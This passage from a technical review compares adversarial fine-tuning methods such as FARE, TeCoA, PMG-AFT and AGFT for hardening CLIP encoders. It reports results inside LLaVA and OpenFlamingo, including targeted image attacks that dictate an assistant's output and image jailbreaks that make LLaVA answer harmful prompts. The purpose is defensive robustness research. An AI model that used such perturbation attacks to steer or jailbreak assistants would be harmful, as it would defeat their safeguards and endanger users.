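FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA at both training budgets. Much of the gain comes from datasets with fine distinctions, where TeCoA had lost the most. At a budget of 2/255, accuracy on car models was 70.5% with FARE and 50.1% with TeCoA, compared with 77.9% for the original CLIP. On flower species, it was 70.6% with FARE, 51.8% with TeCoA and 79.2% with the original CLIP. This fits the explanation that training on TeCoA's class list does not preserve such distinctions.

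The robustness results are mixed. When the attack is twice as strong as the one used in training, FARE's accuracy is 20.5%, against 27.0% for TeCoA. Between the two encoders trained at 4/255, FARE leads by 3.6 points under the weaker attack but by only 0.5 under the stronger one. Most of that 0.5-point lead comes from PCAM, a two-class medical dataset. FARE scores 50.0% there on clean images and 50.2% under attack, which is what a classifier would get by giving nearly every image the same label. Without PCAM, FARE averages 31.0% and TeCoA 30.9%.

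On ImageNet, the 2/255 encoders reach 62.3% robust accuracy with TeCoA and 46.1% with FARE under a 2/255 attack. TeCoA was trained on ImageNet labels, but the two losses also treat images near a class boundary differently. Cross-entropy keeps pushing an image's embedding towards the correct text embedding and away from the others, so an attack has to move it further to change the prediction. FARE trains the embedding to match CLIP's original one. If CLIP placed a dog photograph only 0.03 closer to "dog" than to "cat", perfect training would reproduce that gap. It would also reproduce CLIP's mistakes, because the target for an image that CLIP misclassifies is the misclassified embedding.

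On ViT-B/32, FARE is also weaker under stronger attacks. Schlarmann's group trained encoders with both methods at 1/255 and found them about equally robust to attacks of that size on the zero-shot datasets (38.0% for FARE, 38.2% for TeCoA). At 4/255, FARE fell to 2.9% and TeCoA to 9.6%. Xing and colleagues later retrained both on ImageNet, also at 1/255, and found a large gap even at the training budget. Over 14 datasets, FARE had higher clean accuracy than TeCoA (59.45% against 51.35%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (20.97% against 32.17%). Xing's group used two PGD steps where Schlarmann's used ten, and a higher learning rate that Schlarmann's group had rejected. Either change could account for some of the difference. FARE has higher clean accuracy in both sets of experiments, but its robustness depends much more on the training recipe.

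### Why length matters to an assistant

A classifier that uses cosine similarity would work just as well with a penalty on angles alone. For assistants, which read embeddings at their original length, squared L2 distance has a further benefit. For any two vectors,

$$\|u-v\|_2^2=\big(\|u\|_2-\|v\|_2\big)^2+2\,\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2\,\big(1-\cos(u,v)\big).$$

The first term of the sum measures the difference in length, and the second measures the difference in direction. For the pair in the theorem's example, (3, 4) and (3.3, 3.6), length contributes about 0.014 of the total 0.25, and direction contributes the rest. FARE penalises both, so a connecting layer trained on CLIP's vectors should still receive inputs of about the same length.

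The argument applies to LLaVA only indirectly. LLaVA takes its vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer, while FARE's loss constrains the class token after the last layer. The vectors LLaVA receives stay close to the originals only because the same weights produce them. Experiments are needed to determine whether they stay close enough.

### Swapping the encoder into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo

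Schlarmann's group replaced the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 7B and OpenFlamingo 9B and kept everything else fixed. They tested each model on two captioning datasets, COCO and Flickr30k, and two question-answering datasets, TextVQA and VQAv2. They scored answers by accuracy and captions by CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The table averages the four scores.

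| Encoder (training budget) | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 2/255 | LLaVA, 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, 2/255 | OpenFlamingo, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, undefended | 76.2 | 2.25 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 | 46.4 | 17.9 | 13.3 |
| FARE (2/255) | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 19.7 | 11.9 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 16.5 | 13.7 |
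| FARE (4/255) | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 18.4 | 14.3 |

With the 2/255 encoder, LLaVA lost 5.1 points on clean images after switching to FARE and 14.6 after switching to TeCoA. OpenFlamingo lost 1.6 points with FARE and 6.6 with TeCoA. FARE's advantage is smaller under attack and disappears in one case, OpenFlamingo with the 2/255 encoder under a 4/255 attack.

LLaVA's clean performance fell more on reading text in images than on captioning. Its TextVQA accuracy fell from 37.1% to 31.9% with the 2/255 FARE encoder and to 27.6% with the 4/255 one, a loss of about a quarter. Its COCO score fell by only 11% with the 4/255 encoder. The larger LLaVA-1.5 13B gave much the same clean results.

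The scores under attack were measured on 500 images per dataset with a sequence of attacks. APGD first ran for 100 iterations at low numerical precision against each of several reference captions or answers. Only images that still scored above a threshold then went through a slower attack at higher precision. This sequence is much stronger than the single attack that two of the same researchers had used a year earlier. On 200 COCO images at 2/255, OpenFlamingo with the 4/255 FARE encoder scored 67.9 under the old attack and 30.4 under the new one. The new attack took 40 minutes instead of about five hours.

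The attacks that had transferred from OpenFlamingo to LLaVA no longer worked when LLaVA used the 4/255 FARE encoder. It scored 108.8 on the attacked COCO images that had cut its score to 25.5. An attacker who has only the public CLIP weights therefore gains little against a system that uses FARE, but one who has the FARE weights can still lower the scores, as the table shows.

#### Attacks that dictate the output

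FARE is of practical interest largely because it resists targeted attacks, which make an assistant output an exact sentence. Against LLaVA with the original CLIP, these attacks succeeded in every trial at budgets of both 2/255 and 4/255. With FARE trained at 4/255, they failed in every trial at both budgets. With FARE trained at 2/255, they failed in every trial at 2/255 and succeeded in 3 of 150 trials at 4/255.

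TeCoA trained at 4/255 also blocked every attack, so this kind of protection does not require a proximity penalty. However, the assistant's outputs differed between the two encoders. LLaVA with the TeCoA encoder described an attacked picture of a train as a yellow bus at a gas station, while LLaVA with FARE described it as a yellow train parked on the tracks. For an attacked picture of two horses in snow, LLaVA described a black dog with TeCoA and a horse with FARE.

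The result depends on running the attack long enough. With 500 iterations instead of 10,000, even the undefended LLaVA resisted about 40% of the attacks at 2/255. The finding of zero successes in 150 trials also holds only for small perturbation budgets. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) ran the 10,000-iteration attack at 8/255, and it largely succeeded against FARE.

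#### Hallucination, reasoning and jailbreaks

FARE also makes LLaVA less likely than TeCoA does to report objects that are not in the picture. On POPE, LLaVA scored 84.5 with the original CLIP encoder, 80.8 with the 2/255 FARE encoder and 75.9 with the 2/255 TeCoA encoder. At 4/255, it scored 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA. FARE still lowers performance on unmodified images, and training with a larger perturbation budget lowers it further. The loss was smaller on science questions with pictures, where LLaVA's accuracy fell from 64.5% to 63.4% with the 2/255 FARE encoder and 62.3% with the 4/255 one.

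The jailbreak test gave a different picture. Here the attacker alters an image so that the assistant complies with harmful requests, and the budgets are much larger because the alteration need not be invisible. The group tried 40 harmful prompts on LLaVA with encoders trained at 4/255 and counted how many produced a harmful answer:

| Encoder | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
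| CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| TeCoA | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| FARE | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

With either robust encoder, altering the images by up to 32/255 made few additional prompts succeed, and neither encoder did better than the other. Staying close to CLIP has no obvious advantage here, because the attack fails if the altered image cannot steer the language model, regardless of how good the image description is. About a third of the prompts succeeded without any attack, and changing the image encoder does not prevent those. Schlarmann and colleagues called the test preliminary and warned that it might overestimate robustness, since stronger jailbreak attacks could appear.

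#### A harder test

Malik's group retrained FARE in 2026 at 4/255 for images of 336 by 336 pixels, the size that LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder takes. Replacing that encoder with FARE reduced LLaVA's average captioning score on clean images from 100.3 to 87.6 and its average accuracy on four question-answering datasets from 54.6% to 48.5%. Under a single APGD attack at 8/255, LLaVA with FARE scored 39.0 on captions and 25.9% on questions. A stronger sequence of attacks, which used several reference answers for each image, reduced these scores to 13.0 and 14.2%. LLaVA with undefended CLIP scored 1.1 and 0%.

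Malik and colleagues attribute this ceiling to the requirement that the encoder stay close to CLIP. They compared FARE with an encoder of the same size that had been adversarially trained on web-scale image–text pairs without this requirement, and they retrained LLaVA's other parts to fit it. Under the strong attack, LLaVA with this encoder scored 41.6 on captions and 25.9% on questions, and its clean scores were also higher than FARE's. The comparison changes several things at once, including the amount of adversarial training data and whether LLaVA adapts to the encoder, so it can't single out the penalty as the cause. It does show that anyone able to retrain the assistant, and so give up compatibility with CLIP, can get about three times the captioning score under attack. *AdPO*, which replaces the distance penalty with preference optimisation of the encoder, improved on FARE in the same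 group's tests but stayed weak under the strongest attacks.

### Adding captions to the penalty

FARE ignores text completely, although CLIP is useful because its images and texts share a space. Several methods from 2026 therefore keep a penalty towards the original embeddings and add a loss that ties attacked images to sentences. The most direct extension comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, who had earlier developed PMG-AFT. Their method, DAFT, trains on COCO, where people have written descriptive captions for each photograph. With $t^+$ for the caption of an image, $t^-$ for the most similar caption among the other images in the batch, and $g$ for the frozen text encoder, the loss is

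$$\max\!\big(\cos(f_\theta(z),g(t^-))-\cos(f_\theta(z),g(t^+))+a,\;0\big)+\gamma\,\|f_\theta(z)-f_0(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The second term is the one used in FARE. The caption term is a triplet loss with a margin $a$ of 0.2. If an attacked image has similarity 0.25 to its own caption and 0.20 to the closest wrong one, the term equals 0.20 − 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.15. It reaches zero only when the similarity to the correct caption is higher by at least 0.2. PGD builds the attacked image by maximising the whole loss, so the attack is also optimised to move the image away from its caption.

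Wang's group trained ViT-L/14 encoders with FARE and DAFT on COCO, using a perturbation budget of 4/255. They compared the encoders on 11 classification datasets and, inside LLaVA, on two captioning and four question-answering datasets.

| Test | Attack | FARE | DAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification | none | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Zero-shot classification | 2/255 | 37.7% | 38.9% |
| Zero-shot classification | 4/255 | 21.6% | 23.0% |
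| Captioning (CIDEr) | none | 82.7 | 80.8 |
| Captioning (CIDEr) | 2/255 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| Captioning (CIDEr) | 4/255 | 30.6 | 32.7 |
| Question answering | none | 48.1% | 47.5% |
| Question answering | 2/255 | 29.0% | 30.1% |
| Question answering | 4/255 | 23.6% | 24.5% |

Captions raise scores by one or two points under attack and lower them by one or two on clean images. The distance penalty contributes more to robustness. At 2/255, the caption term alone gave 33.7% on classification and 30.1 on captioning, well below FARE, and adding the penalty raised these to 38.9% and 41.5. Classification stayed between 36.4% and 38.9% as the penalty's weight γ varied from 0.1 to 5, with the best result at 0.5.

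Wang and colleagues conclude from that best value that the two terms matter about equally, but the terms have very different scales. The triplet term is at most 2.2, while the squared distance averaged 81.9 for the FARE encoder that Schlarmann's group measured under attack. If DAFT's embeddings are of similar size, half of that distance is still far larger than the triplet term. The comparison meant to show that captions beat class labels is also unclear. Its scores for labels combined with the squared distance match PMG-AFT's to the decimal on all three tasks, although PMG-AFT uses a KL penalty on predictions.

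The COCO experiments also suggest that TeCoA depends heavily on its class list, which FARE does not use. When trained on COCO, TeCoA averaged 40.4% clean accuracy and 26.9% at 2/255, both far below FARE, although the two had been level at 2/255 after training on ImageNet. COCO labels only 80 object categories, so its class texts constrain the embeddings much less than ImageNet's 1,000 do.

AdvFLYP, from Xing's group, uses the same components in a different order. It starts with CLIP's own pretraining loss, matching attacked images to their texts in one million image–text pairs from the web. It then penalises the distance between the fine-tuned encoder's embedding of the attacked image and two others, the reference encoder's embedding of the same attacked image and the fine-tuned encoder's embedding of the clean one. All embeddings are first scaled to length one, so the penalty depends only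 on their direction. On ViT-B/32, adding the penalty raised average clean accuracy over 14 datasets from 54.27% to 57.50% and left accuracy under AutoAttack almost unchanged, at 35.01% compared with 34.94%. In this setting, the robustness came from the text loss, while the distance penalty preserved CLIP's abilities.

Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, train two encoders side by side, one with TeCoA and one with FARE, instead of using a joint loss. They describe the two as having complementary weaknesses, since the TeCoA encoder struggles with new class names and the FARE encoder is less robust on the classes in the training data. Averaging two separately trained encoders tends to fail because their weights have drifted too far apart, so the method, CARE, adds a cosine loss to each encoder on clean images. The FARE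 encoder learns to match the TeCoA encoder's similarities between images and class texts, and the TeCoA encoder learns to match the FARE encoder's image embeddings. After every step, a running average blends both sets of weights into a third encoder for deployment. Nguyen and colleagues report that this third encoder outperformed the other two on classification and on tasks with vision-language assistants.

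## Penalising KL divergence between predictions

FARE keeps the image embedding close to the pretrained model's. A proximity penalty can also act on the class probabilities that CLIP computes from the embedding, using KL divergence to measure distance, as in PMG-AFT (Wang et al., 2024). PMG-AFT keeps TeCoA's labels and class texts and adds two KL terms to the loss, only one of which involves the pretrained model. Wang's group also trained with different combinations of the terms, and their results show how much of the gain comes from staying close to CLIP.

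### The three terms of PMG-AFT

Each training step starts as in TeCoA. PGD alters an image $x$ to raise the cross-entropy loss, which gives an altered image $z$. The KL terms play no part in the attack. Write $p_\theta$ for the class probabilities of the encoder in training and $p_0$ for those of the reference encoder, both computed over the same list of class texts. The three terms are

$$L_{\text{robust}}=-\log p_{\theta,y}(z),$$

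$$L_{\text{general}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(z)\,\|\,p_0(z)\big),$$

$$L_{\text{clean}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(z)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big),$$

and the optimiser minimises the batch average of

$$L=L_{\text{robust}}+\alpha L_{\text{general}}+\beta L_{\text{clean}},$$

with α = β = 1 in the main experiments.

$L_{\text{robust}}$ is TeCoA's loss. $L_{\text{general}}$ is the proximity penalty and the only term that uses the pretrained model. The pretrained encoder and the encoder in training receive the same altered image, and the penalty grows as their predictions diverge. $L_{\text{clean}}$ is a self-consistency term that compares the predictions of the encoder in training on the altered image and on the original. Despite its name, it does not penalise wrong predictions on clean images.

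Neither KL term alone would produce a useful robust model. Unmodified CLIP has a reference penalty of zero but no robustness. An encoder that predicted "truck" with the same confidence for every image would have a self-consistency loss of zero. At the first update, the two encoders are identical, so the reference term is zero and both misclassify the same altered images. The target is therefore often the wrong class.

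Wang et al. omit the temperature from their softmax formulas. Training presumably includes it, because without it the softmax outputs would be nearly uniform and the KL divergence between them tiny. For small differences in similarity, the KL divergence grows roughly with 1/τ², so removing a temperature of τ = 0.01 would shrink both KL terms about ten-thousandfold and leave little more than the TeCoA loss.

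### What the KL term penalises

Suppose the encoder in training gives an altered photograph the probabilities 0.5 for dog, 0.3 for cat and 0.2 for truck, and the reference encoder gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. PMG-AFT puts the fine-tuned prediction first:

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.2}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1}\approx 0.092 .$$

The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. With the reference first, the result is

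$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2}\approx 0.085 .$$

The order hardly matters here because the distributions are similar, but it matters a lot when one of them gives almost no probability to a class that the other favours. Suppose the reference gives (0.95, 0.0499, 0.0001) and an attack pushes the fine-tuned prediction to (0.45, 0.05, 0.5), with half the probability on "truck". The divergence is 3.92 with the fine-tuned prediction first, but only 0.71 with the reference first, because each class is then weighted by its reference probability, which is 0.0001 for "truck".

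The opposite mistake reverses the ranking. If the reference assigns two classes probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and the fine-tuned encoder assigns them (0.999, 0.001), the divergence is 0.69 with the fine-tuned prediction first and 2.76 with the reference first. PMG-AFT's order therefore gives a large penalty for new confusions and a small one for losing an alternative that was plausible under CLIP. Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025) prefer this order in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* because an attack works by raising the probability of a class that was unlikely for the clean image.

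A large penalty does not always mean a strong pull, though. Write $p$ for the fine-tuned prediction, $q$ for the reference and $s_k$ for the fine-tuned similarity to class $k$ divided by the temperature. The push that gradient descent gives to $s_k$ is

$$p_k\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)-\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}\Big)$$

with the fine-tuned prediction first, and simply $q_k-p_k$ with the reference first. Take an attacked dog photograph that the fine-tuned encoder calls 99% cat, while the reference says 95% dog and 5% cat. The reference-first push towards "dog" is 0.94. The push in PMG-AFT's order is only 0.07, because the factor $p_k$ for dog is 0.01. On images where the attack has succeeded completely, most of the correction has to come from the cross-entropy term, whose push towards the correct class is 0.99.

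There is little experimental evidence on the order of the two predictions in the KL term. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, added a KL term between clean and attacked predictions to TeCoA's loss and tried both orders with ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet. Clean accuracy over 16 datasets was 45.03% with the clean prediction first and 45.05% with the attacked one first. Robust accuracy under 100 PGD steps was 30.12% and 29.98%, respectively. Their term compares predictions on different images, as PMG-AFT's self-consistency term does, so these results are weaker evidence about a penalty towards the reference encoder. Naghavian and Tavassolipour write that their experiments favour putting the attacked prediction first, but the ablations in their paper vary the terms of the loss and not the order. Comparing these papers requires checking the formulas,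 because Lu's group call the attacked-first order "reverse" and Naghavian and Tavassolipour use that word for the clean-first order.

Lu and colleagues think the softmax is the bigger limitation. Its output depends only on differences between similarities, so lowering all three in the earlier dog, cat and truck example by 0.1 would leave every probability unchanged. Their method, UCAT, converts each similarity into an amount of evidence, $\exp((\cos+1)/0.07)$, and uses these amounts as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible probability vectors. Lowering all the similarities by 0.1 then divides the total evidence by about four, and a KL divergence between Dirichlet distributions reflects this change.

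At this level the order of the distributions in the KL term made a large difference. With the attacked image's distribution first, clean accuracy was 54.17% and robust accuracy was 32.20%. With the clean image's distribution first, clean accuracy was 36.72% and robust accuracy was 25.01%, both worse than with TeCoA's loss and no KL term (43.83% and 29.86%).

#### The mutual-information argument

In their supplement, Wang and colleagues justify the KL penalty with information theory. They rewrite the sum of the cross-entropy and reference terms as

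$$H(p_0)-I(p_\theta,p_0)+H(Y,p_\theta),$$

where $H(p_0)$ is the entropy of the reference prediction, $I$ is mutual information and the last part is the cross-entropy with the labels. Since the reference encoder is fixed, they conclude that training maximises the mutual information between the two models.

The derivation does not hold, because it introduces $H(\cdot,\cdot)$ as cross-entropy and then expands it with an identity that is true only of joint entropy. In the example above, the reference prediction (0.95, 0.0499, 0.0001) has an entropy of 0.20 and the divergence from it is 3.92, so the formula would require a mutual information of −3.72, but mutual information cannot be negative. The penalty can be justified without the derivation, because it is smallest when the fine-tuned encoder predicts what CLIP predicts. But the argument gives no independent reason to prefer KL over another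 distance.

### Results on sixteen datasets

Wang's group trained PMG-AFT on TinyImageNet with the same set-up as their TeCoA model, at a perturbation budget of 1/255. They attacked every model with ten PGD steps at that budget. The averages cover the same 16 datasets as before.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, undefended | 59.98% | 17.38% | – |
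| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.76% | 13.79% | 234 |
| TeCoA | 46.99% | 26.96% | 551 |
| PMG-AFT | 55.71% | 31.95% | 849 |

PMG-AFT recovers 8.7 of the 13 points of clean accuracy that TeCoA loses, and its clean accuracy ends slightly above that of fine-tuning without any attack. It also gains five points of robust accuracy. This is measured under a mild attack, since undefended CLIP still classifies 17% of images correctly under it. PMG-AFT's robust accuracy falls to 17.91% under AutoAttack.

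The supplement confirms that TeCoA's PCAM entry was a copying error, and PMG-AFT's row contains the same error. The stated averages are correct when calculated with the supplement's figures of 54.29% and 57.81%.

An epoch with PMG-AFT takes about 1.5 times as long as with TeCoA. After the attack, TeCoA needs one forward and one backward pass, while PMG-AFT needs three forward passes (the altered image through both encoders and the clean image through the one in training) and two backward passes. In one place the paper gives two PGD steps for training and ten for testing, and in another it gives ten for both. Two training steps fit the timings much better, because with ten the attack would take up most of the epoch and the extra passes would add far less than 50%.

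The robustness gain is uneven across datasets. Robustness rose from 40.82% to 66.99% on CIFAR-10, from 24.41% to 38.28% on CIFAR-100 and from 12.57% to 24.15% on EuroSAT. These three datasets account for nearly two thirds of the average improvement. On food, flowers, aircraft and Caltech101, the two methods were within a point of each other. On TinyImageNet itself, PMG-AFT was worse, at 14.84% against 19.33%.

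Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 gave a similar robustness gain, from 21.35% to 26.06%, but clean accuracy rose by less than a point, to 56.68%, because TeCoA had lost only four points there. On CIFAR-100 itself, TeCoA raised clean accuracy from 63.47% to 69.53%, while PMG-AFT lowered it to 60.15%. The penalty keeps the model's predictions close to CLIP's, which leaves less room to improve on CLIP, even on the training images.

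Wang's group repeated the TinyImageNet experiment at 2/255 and 4/255, testing each model at its training budget, and PMG-AFT still led by just under five points of robust accuracy. At 4/255 it averaged 17.80%, against 12.94% for the other method, but it gave little protection on some datasets. On pet breeds, PMG-AFT classified 87.10% of clean images correctly and 0.39% of attacked ones. On car models, neither method classified any attacked images correctly. CIFAR-10 alone accounted for over two fifths of the lead.

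### What each term contributes

The group then trained with seven combinations of weights. TeCoA is the case in which both are zero.

| Reference weight α | Self-consistency weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 46.99% | 26.96% |
| 1 | 0 | 58.28% | 28.44% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.72% | 30.86% |
| 1 | 1 | 55.71% | 31.95% |
| 1 | 2 | 54.19% | 32.52% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 53.37% | 31.28% |
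| 2 | 1 | 57.20% | 29.45% |

The robust accuracy reported here for β = 2 is the mean of the 16 results in the supplement. The supplement gives this mean as 31.52%, apparently a misprint, and therefore names α = β = 1 as the most robust setting. With the corrected mean, β = 2 is slightly more robust than α = β = 1 and 1.5 points less accurate on clean images.

Adding the penalty towards the pretrained model raises clean accuracy by 11.29 points and robust accuracy by 1.48. Adding the self-consistency term raises robust accuracy by another 3.5 points but lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points. Most of the gain in robust accuracy over TeCoA therefore comes from a term that does not involve the pretrained model.

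Even the 1.48 points overstate how much the reference term improves stability. Robust accuracy can rise simply because the model classifies more clean images correctly, which leaves more correct answers that can survive an attack. Dividing robust by clean accuracy corrects for this. TeCoA keeps 57% of its clean accuracy under attack, TeCoA with the reference term keeps 49%, and the full method keeps 57%. On TinyImageNet, the reference term cut robust accuracy from 19.33% to 6.64% while raising clean accuracy from 48.83% to 61.13%, above the original CLIP's 56.03%. The penalty therefore preserves what CLIP learned but makes the encoder somewhat easier to attack, as expected of a term that is minimised by an encoder with no robustness.

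With β fixed at 1, raising α from 0.5 to 2 lifts clean accuracy from 53.37% to 57.20%, while robust accuracy rises slightly and then falls. With α fixed at 1, raising β steadily lowers clean accuracy and raises robustness. Wang's group did not try the self-consistency term without the reference term, so the table does not show how much robustness it would add to plain TeCoA. The run at α = 0.5 suggests that halving the reference penalty reduces robustness only slightly.

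The recovery of clean accuracy on classes outside the training list is surprising, because the KL penalty, like TeCoA's loss, depends only on the probabilities of the training classes. It would not have kept the poodle photograph in the earlier example from drifting to "wolf". However, TeCoA's loss pushes the probability of every incorrect class towards zero, whereas the KL penalty preserves the relative probabilities in the reference prediction, such as a dog photograph looking a little like a wolf and not at all like a bridge. Preserving these across 200 texts constrains the embedding far more than a single label does. The embedding's length is still unconstrained, so nothing in PMG-AFT ensures that LLaVA's connecting layer receives inputs of the usual size.

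In CAW, Naghavian and Tavassolipour use a single KL term to keep predictions both close to CLIP's and stable under attack. It compares the fine-tuned prediction on the altered image with the reference prediction on the clean image. They multiply the term by $1-p_{\theta,y}(z)$, which gives more weight to images whose correct class has low probability after the attack. The weight is 0.1 when the correct class has a probability of 0.9, and 0.9 when that probability is 0.1.

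On TinyImageNet and 14 other datasets, adding CAW's KL term to TeCoA's loss raised clean accuracy from 45.58% to 51.50% and robust accuracy under 100 PGD steps from 30.39% to 33.64%. Adding an L2 penalty between the two encoders' embeddings of the altered image raised them further, to 53.65% and 34.92%. Unlike PMG-AFT's reference term, the KL term improved both figures substantially, though the experiment does not separate the effect of the clean-image target from that of the weighting.

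### Soft predictions instead of labels

AGFT (alignment-guided fine-tuning) drops the labels altogether. Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AGFT*, a paper at the computer-vision conference CVPR, argue that a hard label treats CLIP as an ordinary classifier and discards its knowledge of how an image relates to all the other texts. They keep TeCoA's training loop and replace the label with the reference encoder's probabilities for the clean image. Write $q(x)$ for this target. The loss is

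$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\sum_{k}q_k(x)\log p_{\theta,k}(z).$$

AGFT's loss is a KL penalty, although the paper presents it as cross-entropy. The cross-entropy between the reference prediction $q$ and the fine-tuned model's prediction $p$ equals $H(q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, and $H(q)$ is constant because the reference encoder is frozen. AGFT thus minimises the KL divergence with the reference first, the opposite order from PMG-AFT, and its push on class $k$ is $q_k-p_k$. TeCoA keeps pushing until "dog" reaches 100%, whereas AGFT stops when the attacked photograph gets the 95% dog and 5% cat that CLIP gave the clean one.

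As with FARE, a single term covers both clean and attacked images, and the encoder learns to reproduce CLIP's mistakes on the training images.

#### Calibrating the target

Cui's group found this loss better than labels but not ideal. CLIP's probabilities carry two kinds of information, the relative similarity of the image to each text and the confidence with which CLIP separates them. A robust encoder, in their view, should inherit the relative similarities and not the confidence. They therefore soften the target with a factor γ between 0 and 1:

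$$q_k(x)=\frac{\exp\big(\gamma\cos(f_0(x),g(t_k))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\gamma\cos(f_0(x),g(t_j))/\tau\big)}.$$

The encoder being fine-tuned uses τ without γ. The paper's main setting is γ = 0.4 and τ = 1/180, which multiplies the reference similarities by 72 and the fine-tuned ones by 180. For the dog photograph with similarities 0.27, 0.24 and 0.18, the target is 89.5% dog, 10.3% cat and 0.1% truck, compared with 95%, 5% and 0.01% at CLIP's own temperature.

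Because of the two multipliers, the fine-tuned encoder matches the target exactly only if it shrinks every gap between similarities to γ times CLIP's gap. The dog and cat similarities, 0.03 apart in CLIP, should end up 0.012 apart. Cui's group measured similarities that agree closely with this. In CLIP, the highest similarity on clean images averages 0.292 and the mean over all class texts is 0.217, a gap of 0.075. In the AGFT encoder, these values are 0.180 and 0.150, a gap of 0.029, or 39% of the original.

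This weakens part of the explanation for calibration. Cui and colleagues observe that adversarial fine-tuning lowers confidence and similarity anyway, and use γ to match the target to the encoder's natural scale. But in the same measurements the gap shrinks very little, to 0.073 for TeCoA and 0.068 for PMG-AFT, or 97% and 90% of CLIP's. A factor of 0.4 imposes a new scale on the encoder, and the conference abstract of *AGFT* describes the method as attenuating the robust model's similarities. If calibration helps, the likelier reasons are the softer target and the sharper softmax on the trained side.

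AGFT is also in tension with Lu's argument for UCAT that the absolute level of the similarities is information worth protecting, because AGFT lets the highest similarity fall from 0.292 to 0.180. Each method beat TeCoA in its own experiments. Zero-shot classification depends only on how the similarities rank, but an encoder whose similarities have changed this much has clearly moved away from CLIP's embeddings. Cui's group lists captioning and question answering as future work, so AGFT remains untested as a replacement encoder inside an assistant.

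#### Ablation and results

The group fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on ImageNet for ten epochs, using two PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 1/255, and tested it on ImageNet and 14 other datasets under a 20-step PGD attack. They lowered PMG-AFT's learning rate to suit the larger training set.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, undefended | 66.20% | 6.24% | – |
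| TeCoA | 56.93% | 38.51% | 23.45 |
| PMG-AFT | 59.23% | 41.66% | 34.36 |
| AGFT, CLIP's own temperature (γ = 1, 1/τ = 100) | 60.97% | 45.07% | – |
| AGFT, calibrated (γ = 0.4, 1/τ = 180) | 61.35% | 46.57% | 25.96 |

Most of AGFT's improvement over TeCoA comes from replacing the labels. Without calibration, AGFT scores 4.0 points higher on clean images and 6.6 points higher under attack. Calibration adds another 0.4 and 1.5 points, respectively. The target takes only one extra forward pass, and an epoch lasts 11% longer than TeCoA's. AutoAttack reduces AGFT's robust accuracy to 42.81%, a larger drop than for the other methods.

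The paper's grid shows how the two settings interact. Each cell gives clean and then robust accuracy.

| 1/τ | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.4 | γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.65 / 44.94 | 62.05 / 44.72 | 62.20 / 43.17 | 63.23 / 33.29 |
| 140 | 60.49 / 45.87 | 61.31 / 46.11 | 61.90 / 45.41 | 62.19 / 40.41 |
| 180 | 59.53 / 46.19 | 60.39 / 46.57 | 61.35 / 46.57 | 62.00 / 43.00 |
| 220 | 58.79 / 46.25 | 59.55 / 46.79 | 60.68 / 47.08 | 61.77 / 44.38 |

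A smaller γ always improves clean accuracy. Robust accuracy collapses when the target becomes too flat, as in the top right corner, because a target that barely separates the classes does little to train the encoder to keep them apart under attack. A larger 1/τ sharpens the target and brings training closer to hard labels.

At CLIP's 1/τ of 100, softening the target only reduces robustness, so calibration helps only when both are changed together. The grid shows averages over the test datasets, so a setting picked from it is partly fitted to them. That could account for some of the 1.5 points, but not for AGFT's lead at CLIP's original temperature.

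To check whether the encoder preserves CLIP's predictions, Cui's group compared the five most probable classes for an image before and after fine-tuning. They measured overlap as the number of classes on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so lists that share four classes score 67% and lists that share three score 43%. The overlap with CLIP's list for the clean image was 62.48% for AGFT and 48.01% for TeCoA. Under attack, the overlaps fell to 56.12% and 42.98%.

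AGFT's gains over TeCoA are largest where TeCoA lost the most accuracy. Clean accuracy rose from 56.24% to 72.14% on dishes and from 33.88% to 45.69% on car models. On EuroSAT's satellite images, AGFT reached 25.06%, slightly below TeCoA's 27.22% and far below CLIP's 45.40%. FARE, which penalises changes in the embeddings, had a similar collapse on EuroSAT, so neither kind of penalty prevented the loss on images very different from the training photographs.

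AGFT's advantage over TeCoA grew with the perturbation budget used in training. At 4/255, AGFT reached 49.47% clean accuracy and 24.98% robust accuracy, compared with 38.20% and 14.84% for TeCoA. With a convolutional ResNet encoder, AGFT was still more robust than TeCoA (34.69% against 31.00%) but slightly less accurate on clean images.

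## Which distance, which layer and which reference image

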